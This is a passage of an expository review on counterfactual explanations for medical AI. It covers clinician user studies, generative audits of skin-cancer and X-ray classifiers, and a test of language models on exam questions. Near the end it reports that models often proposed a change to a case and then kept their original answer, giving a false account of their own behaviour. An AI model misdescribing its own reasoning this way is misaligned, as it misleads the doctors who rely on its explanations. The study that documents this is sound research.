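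The calculation uses a network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms whose links represent causes. Doctors and epidemiologists set its probabilities from published data and expert judgement. In the network, each disease can produce a symptom independently of the others, and having another disease never makes a symptom go away. These assumptions are often reasonable but can fail. For example, an underactive thyroid can slow the racing heartbeat that an infection would otherwise cause.

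Richens and colleagues tested both rankings on 1,671 written cases. Each of 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 of the cases and could list several diseases for each. The programs had to give lists of the same length. On average, the doctors' lists included the correct disease 71.40 per cent of the time, compared with 72.52 per cent for the ranking by probability and 77.26 per cent for the causal ranking, although both rankings used the same network. The causal ranking placed the correct disease higher than the ranking by probability did in about a quarter of the cases and lower in 2 per cent. The improvement was largest for rare diseases. When only the top-ranked disease counted, the causal ranking's advantage shrank to 2.5 per cent.

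Since the network stayed the same, the improvement must come from the causal question. But other doctors invented the cases, which are tidier than real patients, and the test checked only the diagnoses. It did not measure how many symptoms went away when a disease was cured, so the causal counterfactuals themselves remain untested. The paper originally declared no competing interests, but Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) disclosed in *Author Correction* that all three worked for Babylon Health, a digital health company.

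The method also derives its counterfactuals from assumptions about how diseases cause symptoms, which is quite different from explaining a prediction. The same calculation would be impossible on eCARTv5, because its decision trees contain no such assumptions.

### Testing a counterfactual on patients

A counterfactual from a predictive model can still suggest a hypothesis. Boge and Mosig find it attractive that researchers could, in theory, test this hypothesis by changing the patient as the counterfactual describes and seeing whether the disease changes too. They add that this is rarely possible in practice. Nobody can reshape part of a tumour to match an altered image, and it is generally impossible to change one specific gene or a patient's age.

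They believe that a successful test would be evidence that the model's output was correct. It would be more direct evidence for the causal hypothesis, and one can be right without the other. If a trial found that sedation helps nobody, the counterfactual would still accurately describe how the alarm behaves.

Such a trial might enrol 2,000 patients exactly like the invented one and give half of them the sedative at random. If the alarm's estimate of 0.40 is accurate for untreated patients, about 400 in each group will deteriorate, even though the alarm has stopped sounding for everyone in the sedated group. If the researchers measured success by the risk score, they would conclude that the sedative works, so they have to count the patients who deteriorate instead. An ethics committee wouldn't approve this trial, but it might approve one that compared two antibiotics for the infection if doctors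 didn't know which was better.

The hypothesis about fibre would be far easier to test than one about diabetes, which people develop over years and usually only once. Researchers could give the same people otherwise identical lunches with 1 gram or 5 grams of fibre, in random order over several weeks, and compare the readings from the glucose sensors. Because glucose returns to normal between lunches, each person could try both versions many times.

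A trial also tests a treatment, which may change more than the number in the counterfactual. People with low HDL have more heart attacks, so drug companies developed medicines to raise it. One of them, torcetrapib, raised HDL by about 70 per cent, but its main trial stopped early in 2006 because more of the patients who took it died. The drug also raised blood pressure, so the trial alone couldn't show whether higher HDL was useless or the drug had other harmful effects. Karimi and colleagues call interventions that change several variables at once "fat-hand" interventions.

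Natural experiments can help when a trial is impossible or ambiguous. Some people inherit a gene variant that raises their HDL and has little effect on other blood fats. They had no fewer heart attacks than other people, which suggests that HDL is mainly a marker of risk.

Researchers could estimate how much intensive care protected asthmatic patients with pneumonia by studying days when the unit was full. If some of these patients went to an ordinary ward only because intensive care had no bed, their outcomes could be compared with those of the patients it admitted. The comparison would be fair only if a full unit didn't harm patients in other ways, for instance by leaving fewer nurses for the wards. The pneumonia project also needed evidence about patients treated at home, and this comparison would provide little of it.

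## Do counterfactuals help clinicians decide?

A counterfactual explanation could improve a clinician's decision even if it can't guide treatment. A nurse who reads that a difference of three breaths a minute triggered an alert might recount the patient's breaths. But the explanation might also reassure her that the software is reliable, and lead her to call intensive care for a patient who doesn't need it. Only experiments with people can show which happens more often, and few have been done. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any test on users.

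Researchers who do run such tests often treat four different outcomes as one. A clinician may like an explanation, feel that she understands the model better, change her mind about the patient, or decide correctly more often. Only the last outcome meets the requirement that explanations help detect errors, and the other three don't guarantee it. AICare's users, for example, became more confident without becoming measurably more accurate. A review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

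### What clinicians expect to like

Clinicians who hear about counterfactual explanations before using them tend to welcome them. In interviews for *Designing for Complementarity* (2024), clinicians who work with diagnostic images said they usually make decisions by counterfactual reasoning, and they liked the prospect of software that supported it. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) calls counterfactual explanations highly useful if developers introduce them correctly, and recommends them for teaching junior doctors. But doctors' own counterfactual reasoning is mostly about patients and diseases, so they may expect help with that and instead get a statement about a model.

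In a study by Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), *Human-centered XAI*, six Dutch paediatricians with an average of almost 19 years of experience read about an invented seven-year-old girl with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They then rated 20 kinds of information that a diagnostic program might give them, once assuming that its diagnosis matched theirs and once assuming that it found nothing wrong.

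In both situations, all six gave high ratings to the evidence for and against the diagnosis, other possible diagnoses, the program's certainty and its record on similar cases. "The likely diagnosis if feature X had not been A but B" was among the few items with a middling or low median rating in at least one situation. They gave higher ratings to a closely related item, the value of a feature at which the diagnosis would have changed. This second item is closer to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, so the study is weaker evidence against counterfactuals than the first item's rating suggests.

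The same six paediatricians later judged mock-up screens for each kind of information. Most found the counterfactual screen understandable, but one did not. Schoonderwoerd's team had written the program's diagnoses and explanations by hand, and all six doctors had diagnosed ADHD before seeing them. The ratings therefore show what experienced doctors think they would want, and the doctors were not making real decisions when they gave them.

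### Thirty-nine clinicians and five alerts

Brown and colleagues ran a larger and more realistic comparison, using software-generated explanations for their ward model, which they had trained on 284,302 admissions to the University of Chicago's hospitals. The 39 participants, from Chicago and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, included 21 nurses and 17 physicians, most of them trainees.

The team made five synthetic patients by taking records from the top 5 per cent of predicted risk and altering some values to raise the risk further. A physician on the team checked that the results were realistic and looked high-risk. For each patient, participants learned that the model had raised an alert, studied a table of 13 of its 55 inputs, and ranked the five findings they thought pointed most strongly to danger. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, one at a time in random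 order. After each explanation, they could revise their ranking, and they rated the explanation's effects on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Average result per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule | Attribution's lead over counterfactual, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 (p = 0.007) |
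| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.18 (p = 0.010) |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.23 (p = 0.001) |
| Number of findings re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.31 (p = 0.005) |

(The statements in quotation marks paraphrase the survey. The adjustment allows for the order of the explanations, the case and the participants' backgrounds.)

Attributions scored highest on every measure, but by small margins. Their lead of 0.17 in trust is equivalent to one answer in six moving up a single step, such as from neutral to "I agree somewhat". When participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Attributions kept a significant lead in how much participants felt influenced by the explanations, scoring 0.59 against 0.21 for counterfactuals.

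The written comments were much less favorable to counterfactuals. Of 23 comments about them, 15 were negative, 4 were positive and 4 were mixed, whereas 15 of the 24 comments about attributions were positive. Rules also received more negative comments than positive ones. The paper counts the comments but doesn't quote them, so the complaints might concern counterfactuals in general, the charts, or the CoMTE method, which replaces whole series of measurements with another patient's. Even so, 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted several kinds of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions.

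Physicians considered explanations more important at the end than at the start (an average of 1.89, up from 1.50), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so there is less for an explanation to influence.

The ranking task is the only measure that doesn't rely on self-reports, and it favours attributions. Participants had to rank findings by importance, and an attribution already scores them that way. The attribution charts also showed more findings, 5.6 on average compared with 3.8 for counterfactuals, because the team added any input that appeared in the other two explanations. A clinician could instead learn from a counterfactual how close the patient was to the threshold, without changing her ranking of the findings.

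It's also unclear whether the new rankings were better than the old ones, since there was no correct ranking to compare them with. Brown and colleagues' data show that explanations changed some opinions, which is weaker than their conclusion that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions by highlighting important findings.

### What high-risk alerts can't show

Every case in the study was an alert that a physician had already found credible. Participants never had to accept or dismiss an alert, and because the patients were synthetic, there were no outcomes to show whether participants were right.

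Suppose one explanation raises trust in correct alerts and lowers it in false ones, while another raises trust in every alert by the same amount. Only the first would help a nurse catch a mistake, but both would get the same trust score in the study, which used five credible alerts. Its results therefore don't show which kind of explanation a counterfactual resembles. They also don't show that attributions are safer because clinicians trust them more. If attributions also raised trust in false alerts, that would be a reason to avoid using them.

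Brown and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work, that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the model is wrong. But they base their recommendation to make attributions the main kind of explanation on what clinicians valued. That is reasonable advice about which kind of explanation to design first, though it doesn't establish which kind makes patients safer.

### Stroke therapists and a model that was usually wrong

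Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, gave clinicians a lot of wrong advice. Seven therapists with an average of 13 years of experience and ten students with no experience watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored how fully each person completed the movement and whether the person compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning. They first scored each video on their own, then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and could change their answer.

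In one condition, participants saw a chart of the three features that mattered most to the network, such as the elbow's range of movement, for the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the other, they also saw written counterfactuals, which described how those features would have to change for the network to give a different score. The experiment therefore tested what counterfactuals add to an attribution, not how they perform alone. Each participant judged eight cases per condition, and the network was right in three and wrong in five.

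| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores rejected | 11 more, out of 35 | 28 more, out of 50 |
| Right scores rejected | 6 more, out of 21 | 4 more, out of 30 |
| Correct decisions overall | 5 more, out of 56 | 24 more, out of 80 |

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21 per cent. That figure is the 29 additional correct decisions divided by all 136 decisions in a condition, including those where the network was right. Among the 85 wrong outputs alone, participants rejected 39 more with counterfactuals, a difference of 46 percentage points.

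Counterfactuals made the therapists more sceptical of all the network's scores but hardly better at telling right ones from wrong ones, so this seemingly even better result calls for caution. The share of wrong scores they rejected rose by 31 percentage points, and the share of right scores they rejected rose by 29. They still made better decisions overall because the network was wrong in most cases.

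No hospital would knowingly buy a network like that. If the therapists reacted the same way to a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, then in 100 cases they would reject about 6 more of the 20 wrong scores and about 23 more of the 80 right ones, making about 17 more mistakes than with the chart alone. The laypeople, who were more selective, would make about as many mistakes as with the chart alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that rejecting good advice can also harm patients, and argues that appropriate reliance means accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice.

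This calculation shows how much depends on the model's accuracy, but it isn't a forecast. Six rejections among seven therapists is a very small number, and therapists might be less suspicious of a model that made fewer mistakes. Scores were also counted as "right" if they matched the judgement of a single expert therapist, so some rejections may have been reasonable disagreements. The therapists' overall gain of five correct decisions was not significant at the 5 per cent level, whereas the laypeople's gain was.

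The paper's other measure of performance shows a smaller benefit. Lee and Chew compared each group's F1-score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, before and after the group saw the network's wrong outputs. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals added. Laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points. If counterfactuals had caused the laypeople to reject 28 more of the 50 wrong outputs, their two declines would probably differ by much more than 4 points. Part of the difference in rejections may therefore have existed in the participants' first judgements, before they saw any explanation.

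Participants rated the system as more useful, less frustrating and less work when it showed only the chart. They also trusted it more, at 74 out of 100 compared with 45 when it included counterfactuals. Both versions were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, so the lower trust score was closer to the system's actual accuracy. Lee and Chew take this as a sign that counterfactuals help people estimate a model's accuracy, but participants might also have rated the system lower because they found it tiresome. One therapist thought the text "could be more confusing", and therapists took 70 seconds per case with counterfactuals and 49 without.

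This experiment separates how much participants liked an explanation from how it affected their decisions more clearly than any other clinical study of counterfactuals discussed here. If Lee and Chew had asked only for ratings, the chart would have seemed clearly better.

### Ranges and house prices

Röber and colleagues, three of whom had earlier interviewed the Dutch clinicians, suspected that the usual counterfactual gives people too little information because it shows only one altered case. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input, such as a respiratory rate of 20 to 25, similar to the region of stability on an explanation card.

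They tested the idea on 236 online users who estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model. Each user got attributions, ordinary counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

In the first 20 rounds, users saw the model's estimate and gave their own. Those with interval counterfactuals came closer to the true price than those without explanations. The two groups given other explanations also did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. In the next 20 rounds, users guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. No kind of explanation made them better at this, which casts doubt on whether interval counterfactuals had taught them how the model works.

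The last 30 rounds measured reliance directly. Users saw a house and chose whether to estimate its price themselves or let the model do it. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a £50 gift card. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the groups given attributions or ordinary counterfactuals did not.

In half of these rounds, the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. The interval counterfactuals then had no effect, and every group left most of the estimates to the model. People who lack information seem to defer to a model whether or not they have seen explanations of its earlier predictions. A nurse whose patient has no recent lactate result is in a similar position, though she can order the test. Her mistakes would also be far more serious, because they could harm a patient, while the participants stood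 to lose only a gift card.

Röber and colleagues found significant differences only between the group given interval explanations and the group given none, not between kinds of explanation, although they write that their results clearly show the superiority of interval explanations. Users generally made smaller errors when they followed the model, so relying on it more was mostly sensible in this study. But the study kept the model's accuracy the same throughout, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the interval group would also have followed a bad model.

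### Does any explanation make a model look competent?

Some critics think the content of an explanation hardly matters, because people take the presence of any explanation as a sign that a system is competent and so follow the system more, even when it is wrong. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that an explanation may create trust even when its content is random. Lee and Chew cite a similar result from an earlier experiment on spotting deception. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would have experts check a system's outputs against real results instead of trying to build trust with post hoc explanations.

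The best evidence for the charge comes from explanations written in fluent text. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study in which laypeople diagnosed conditions from images with help from AI. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4 per cent. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with these explanations and by 14.6 per cent with the AI's answer alone. In both cases, the explanations made people follow the AI more.

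The house-price experiment is evidence against the general charge that any explanation increases reliance by acting as a signal of competence, since attributions and ordinary counterfactuals had no clear effect. Interval counterfactuals did increase reliance, and the charge could still be true of them because the experiment couldn't separate deserved trust from undeserved trust.

Lee and Chew's results are harder for the critics to explain, because participants in the counterfactual condition saw more explanation but trusted the system less. But all participants saw the chart, so the experiment can't show whether the chart had raised overreliance above the level for a score alone. If it had, the counterfactuals may only have reversed part of that increase.

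Participants in Brown and colleagues' study said that all three kinds of explanation increased their trust, as the critics would predict. But they saw no false alerts, so their increased trust could equally be an appropriate response to good advice.

Results from other clinical studies are mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations and performed better overall with explanations than without them. It also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that seemed highly reassuring. This suggests a narrower charge, that explanations are dangerous when they are easy to read and give people no reason to doubt.

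Counterfactuals may be safer in this respect because they make the reader imagine a different output. Lee and Chew predicted that this would make people think harder about the network's score. Therapists spent an extra 21 seconds on each case, which fits that prediction but also fits the simpler explanation that the text was hard to read. Lee and Chew hope that better graphics will make counterfactuals more popular, but if the effort made people careful, better graphics could remove the benefit.

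The benefit could also fade with repetition. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's answer and are different from counterfactuals. Showing them only when users' trust was high reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Lee and Chew's participants saw eight counterfactuals, but a ward nurse might see one with every alert for years.

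### What a decisive trial would measure

Researchers testing counterfactuals on the ward first need to define wrong advice. A false alarm isn't necessarily an error by the model, because most patients with a 40 per cent risk of deteriorating will not deteriorate. Researchers could ask clinicians to estimate a patient's risk before and after seeing the model's output, then compare both estimates with outcomes across many such patients. They could also include cases with a known fault, such as a respiratory rate entered as 28 when the patient was breathing 18 times a minute, or a condition that the model has no data on. A counterfactual that names the respiratory rate could help clinicians notice the wrong entry, but it could hardly help them notice the missing condition.

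The trial would assign clinicians at random to see one of the following:

- the patient's record without the model;
- the model's output alone;
- the output with an attribution;
- the output with a counterfactual;
- the output with a sham counterfactual, which looks the same but names an input and a value chosen at random;
- the output with a reminder to check the patient's data again.

The sham counterfactual would test the claim that content doesn't matter. If clinicians followed wrong advice as often with a true counterfactual as with a sham, the true one's content would not be helping them reject that advice. Comparison with the reminder would show whether a counterfactual does more than make people slow down.

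The main result should be the share of decisions clinicians get right when the model is as accurate as it is in ordinary use. The researchers would also need to report how often clinicians accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, because the overall share can hide general scepticism like that of the therapists in Lee and Chew's study. Trust, understanding and preference would be worth recording only to help explain the decisions.

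Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose clinicians accept half of all wrong advice when they see only the model's output, and counterfactuals reduce this to 40 per cent. The trial would need about 390 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, whereas Lee and Chew's therapists made 35 in each condition. In practice it would need more than 390, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

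Collecting that many errors is slow if the model is good. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, a clinician has to judge 100 cases to see about 10 errors. Researchers could include extra errors and adjust the results afterwards, but participants might notice how often the model failed and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Clinicians should also know how well the model has performed in earlier tests. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, but its participants got no information about earlier tests and probably assumed that someone had validated the system.

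If counterfactuals passed this test on written cases, the next step would be a trial on real wards, without the sham. Hospitals could randomly assign whole wards to show alerts with or without counterfactuals for several months, long enough for the novelty to wear off. Researchers would count how many patients died or reached intensive care too late and how many went there unnecessarily, and measure how much time staff spent on each alert.

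## Can counterfactuals expose a medical model's errors?

Developers and hospitals can use counterfactuals to look for faults in a model long before a trial on the wards. Cinà and colleagues recommend explanations for this purpose, and so does Marzyeh Ghassemi, despite her doubts about showing them to doctors. A tester can take her time over hundreds of cases and doesn't have to diagnose any of the patients.

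Models that read medical images have a history of such faults. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a pneumonia model that used the left and right markers on the X-ray to infer which hospital a patient was in. Models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A skin-cancer program with European approval responded to the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers showed this by comparing its outputs before and after they applied the ink.

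The ink experiment changed only the ink, but the researchers had to suspect the ink before they could test it. Counterfactual images can reveal faults that researchers didn't already suspect.

### Altering a photograph until the output changes

A search for counterfactuals can change named quantities in a table of laboratory results, but only pixels in a photograph. Altering pixels freely tends to produce meaningless speckles. Researchers therefore train a second network, the generator, to redraw the photograph so that the classifier's output changes but the image still looks real.

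DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, did this for programs that detect skin cancer. Their generator receives a photograph and a target, such as a malignancy score between 0.9 and 1. During training it incurs a penalty in three situations:

- another network, the discriminator, can tell the new image from real photographs;
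- the classifier's score for the new image misses the target;
- running the new image back through the generator, with the original score as the target, doesn't roughly restore the original photograph.

The third penalty discourages unnecessary changes. The method's inventors suggested a weight of 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that people could see the differences. Their counterfactuals therefore contain larger changes than are needed to alter the output.

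The generator makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier scores as benign and one it scores as malignant. A physician has to compare the two versions and name what changed, because the generator doesn't describe the difference.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

The audit covered five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an academic model with a later version approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps for the public. SIIM-ISIC is a scaled-down imitation of the model that won a 2020 competition. The classifiers had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes such as moles. The team used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic ones, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

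The team discarded pairs with visible flaws and pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. That left 192 photographs with a usable pair for all five classifiers, or 960 pairs. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was "malignant". They judged which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, at first in their own words and later mostly from a menu based on those answers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

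| What differed between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Higher score, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Influenced DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Influenced some classifiers, SIIM-ISIC most | Yes, as a specific sign of melanoma |
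| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Higher or lower score, depending on the classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines, though they can indicate sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually a lower score on dermoscopic images, sometimes a higher one on ordinary photographs | No |
| Pinker image | Higher score from Scanoma, lower from DeepDerm | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Higher score on ordinary photographs | No |

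Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, so all five depended heavily on a feature dermatologists also use. ModelDerm used this feature in the wrong direction on dermoscopic images, which were missing from its training data.

Scanoma's ratings of which version looked more malignant best matched the dermatologists', but other classifiers were more accurate. A tester therefore can't rank models by accuracy from how medically sensible the basis for their predictions looks. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 photographs that included many patients with dark skin and some rare conditions.

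The finding about darker surrounding skin may help explain that failure. The effect was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. But the generator may have been imitating dim lighting rather than darker skin, and it's impossible to tell which from the images. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, because many cameras reproduce dark skin poorly, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting could treat patients with dark skin differently.

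The audit also doesn't show how a classifier came to depend on a feature. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes raised the score on ordinary photographs, but hair usually lowered the score on dermoscopic images. Developers would have to search the training data for the cause before they could correct it.

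### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

A redrawn photograph can differ from the original in several ways at once. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses StylEx, a Google method, to vary one feature at a time. StylEx trains a generator with many internal settings, each of which ideally controls one visible feature, such as the width of a blood vessel. The software turns each setting up and down on many images and keeps those that most often move the classifier's output by more than 0.15. Experts then watch an animation of each remaining feature increasing and decreasing.

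The team applied StylEx to eight tasks using chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the front of the eye. Several results matched medical knowledge, which served as a check that the method could find features already known to be important. For example, spoke-like streaks in the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and an enlarged heart raised the predicted probability that an X-ray was abnormal.

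Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low levels of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood. It also raised the predicted probability that the person was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The classifier had probably learned to use make-up as a sign of sex. This might improve its accuracy on similar patients, but the classifier could miss anaemia in a woman who wears no make-up.

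Lang and colleagues convened a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, because an ophthalmologist alone might have concentrated on the blood vessels in the eye. The clinicians named each visible change, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. The panel then sorted the features into known associations, associations that need more statistical work, possible discoveries and probable confounders, which are features that accompany a condition for some outside reason. One purpose was to stop people from mistaking the effects of social conditions for biology. For example, when denser-looking bones raised a classifier's estimated probability that a patient was Black, the panel declined to treat this as a biological difference between races.

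The panel's first guesses could be wrong. In another test of the race classifier, higher collarbones on an X-ray lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to appear higher on X-rays taken at the bedside, and the panel expected Black patients to be overrepresented among those, which would have raised the probability. In a blog post about the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report finding a racial imbalance between bedside and standard X-rays in the data that fits the classifier's behaviour. This supports the imbalance as an explanation, though the original paper calls for further investigation.

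### Changes that the generator adds

A visible difference between two images may not be what changed the classifier's output. The generator might lighten a mole and smooth the surrounding skin when the classifier responds only to the mole. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods use one opaque model to explain another, so a change may come from the classifier, from what the generator learned about normal images, or from the search method. *TACE* (2024), which presents a rival method, reports that StylEx often changes the shape of the whole organ.

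Cooke, Jung and colleagues used their own program, *RoentMod* (2025), to measure how often this happens. The tester types a finding, such as "right upper lobe mass", and the program adds it to a normal chest X-ray without using the classifier. The team ran four published models on the edited images and found that adding one disease altered the predictions for all the others they tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia.

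Two radiology readers judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. But for most diseases, RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the images without being prompted to. A model that then gives a higher probability of an enlarged heart may be right. The result for hernia is better evidence of a fault, because RoentMod rarely added medically unrelated diseases other than an enlarged heart or fluid. Cooke and colleagues also warn that RoentMod may make changes too subtle for radiologists to see.

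DeGrave and colleagues used several controls against this problem:

- *A different discriminator.* The original version compared each new image only with real images that already had the desired score. If those happened to contain more ruler marks, the generator could learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. The new version compares each image with real photographs of every kind.
- *Two opposing versions.* If the generator smooths the skin in everything it draws, both the benign and the malignant versions will have smooth skin, and the dermatologists will see no difference.
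- *Retraining.* The team trained generators again from scratch and found that the same features differed between the versions.
- *A direct test.* Software shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula, with no generator involved. Pinker images again got lower scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma.

The direct test is the strongest of the four controls because it uses real photographs and changes only the feature being tested. It is also the hardest to apply to other features. A formula can alter colour, but no reliable method can add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The evidence for most features in the table therefore comes from the other three controls.

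Kelly and colleagues do not use a generator. Their software first finds the small sets of pixels that cause the classifier to label images as diseased. For a scan labelled healthy, it picks the most similar diseased image and moves the pixel values in a small area of the scan towards the values it found in that image. If necessary, it enlarges the area until the label changes. On 560 brain scans labelled tumour-free, the better version of the method changed the label in 85 per cent of cases while staying within a fixed limit on how different the image could look.

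Kelly and colleagues argue that the altered patch needn't be clinically plausible in an audit, since a classifier that reports a tumour because of a meaningless patch has a fault worth knowing about. They are right, but the fault may never affect a patient if no real scan contains such a patch. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that some tiny alterations change a model's output without revealing anything about the concepts it normally uses. A tester who wants to know how a classifier handles real patients' scans still needs realistic images, and so has to control for what the image generator adds.

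### Six language models and 150 exam questions

A language model can write its own counterfactual, which makes an audit much less work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions from a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The models were GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, MiniMax M2.5 and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B. Most are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform.

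After answering a question, each model received a different answer option as a target. It had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and then answer the altered question. In one successful attempt, a man weighing 50 kg needed a heparin dose of 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma changed his weight to 100 kg and correctly answered 3,000 units. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed a young man with signs of Crohn's disease to a young woman, but its answer stayed the same.

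Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3 per cent) were valid, meaning that the answer changed to the target and the change to the question was plausible and limited. The answer did not change to the target in 385 attempts, the model changed too much in 175, and it merely restated the target in 104. The other eight were unreadable. MedGemma answered 87.1 per cent of the original questions correctly and produced valid counterfactuals in 63.3 per cent of its attempts. DeepSeek answered 81.6 per cent correctly and produced valid counterfactuals in 10.0 per cent of its attempts.

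These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some targets may be unreachable by any small change. But the 385 cases also reveal a problem, because when a model proposes a change and then keeps its answer, its account of its own behaviour is false and would mislead a doctor who asked what would change the answer.

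Purkayastha and colleagues distinguish facts that support an answer from changes that would alter it. In the Crohn's case, a blood test showing inflammation supports the diagnosis, but a normal result probably wouldn't overturn it, because the scan shows the patchy thickening of the bowel typical of the disease. The study tested only whether a model could identify what would point to another disease, which a model could fail to do even if it listed every supporting fact correctly.

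A separate test added a sentence giving the patient's sex and describing them as White, Black or Hispanic. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3 per cent). The paper's rates for the individual models range from 16.0 per cent for MedGemma to 59.3 per cent for OpenBioLLM and average 36 per cent. Every model had the same number of comparisons, so this average should equal the overall rate of 20.3 per cent. At least one set of figures must be wrong or measure something else.

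The added sentence also had a flaw much like the image generator's. It made the patient 45 unless the question already opened with the patient's age in a form the software recognised. One altered question began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". If a model's answer to that question changed, the cause might be race, sex, age or the contradictory wording. The models also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary somewhat from run to run. A better test would keep the patient's age, add a sentence of the same form without race or sex, and subtract the changes that occur when a model is given the same question twice.

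GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged whether the explanations, including its own, contained stereotypes, and flagged 3,128 of them. It flagged about five of every six comparisons for GLM, which suggests that either GLM is very biased or the judge is oversensitive. No clinician checked the flags. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose which cases clinicians should review, not as proof of harm.

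### A fault in the model and a patient's diagnosis

Suppose a classifier gives a mole a score of 0.55, just above its threshold of 0.50, and the score falls to 0.45 when software removes a pink tint from the photograph. The tester has found a fault, because the colour of the light can't make a mole malignant. To find it, the tester needed only the classifier, the two images and that piece of medical knowledge. The doctor now has a reason to photograph the mole again in better light. She still doesn't know whether it is malignant, and a biopsy could be far more informative than more altered photographs.

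A classifier can make a wrong diagnosis for medically sound reasons, and a counterfactual may not expose the error. In one of DeGrave and colleagues' examples, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as melanoma, and the counterfactual indicated that it did so because of the lesion's dark colour and irregular pigment network. The team's dermatologists found the lesion suspicious for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy. A classifier can also identify a melanoma correctly partly because the photograph is pink.

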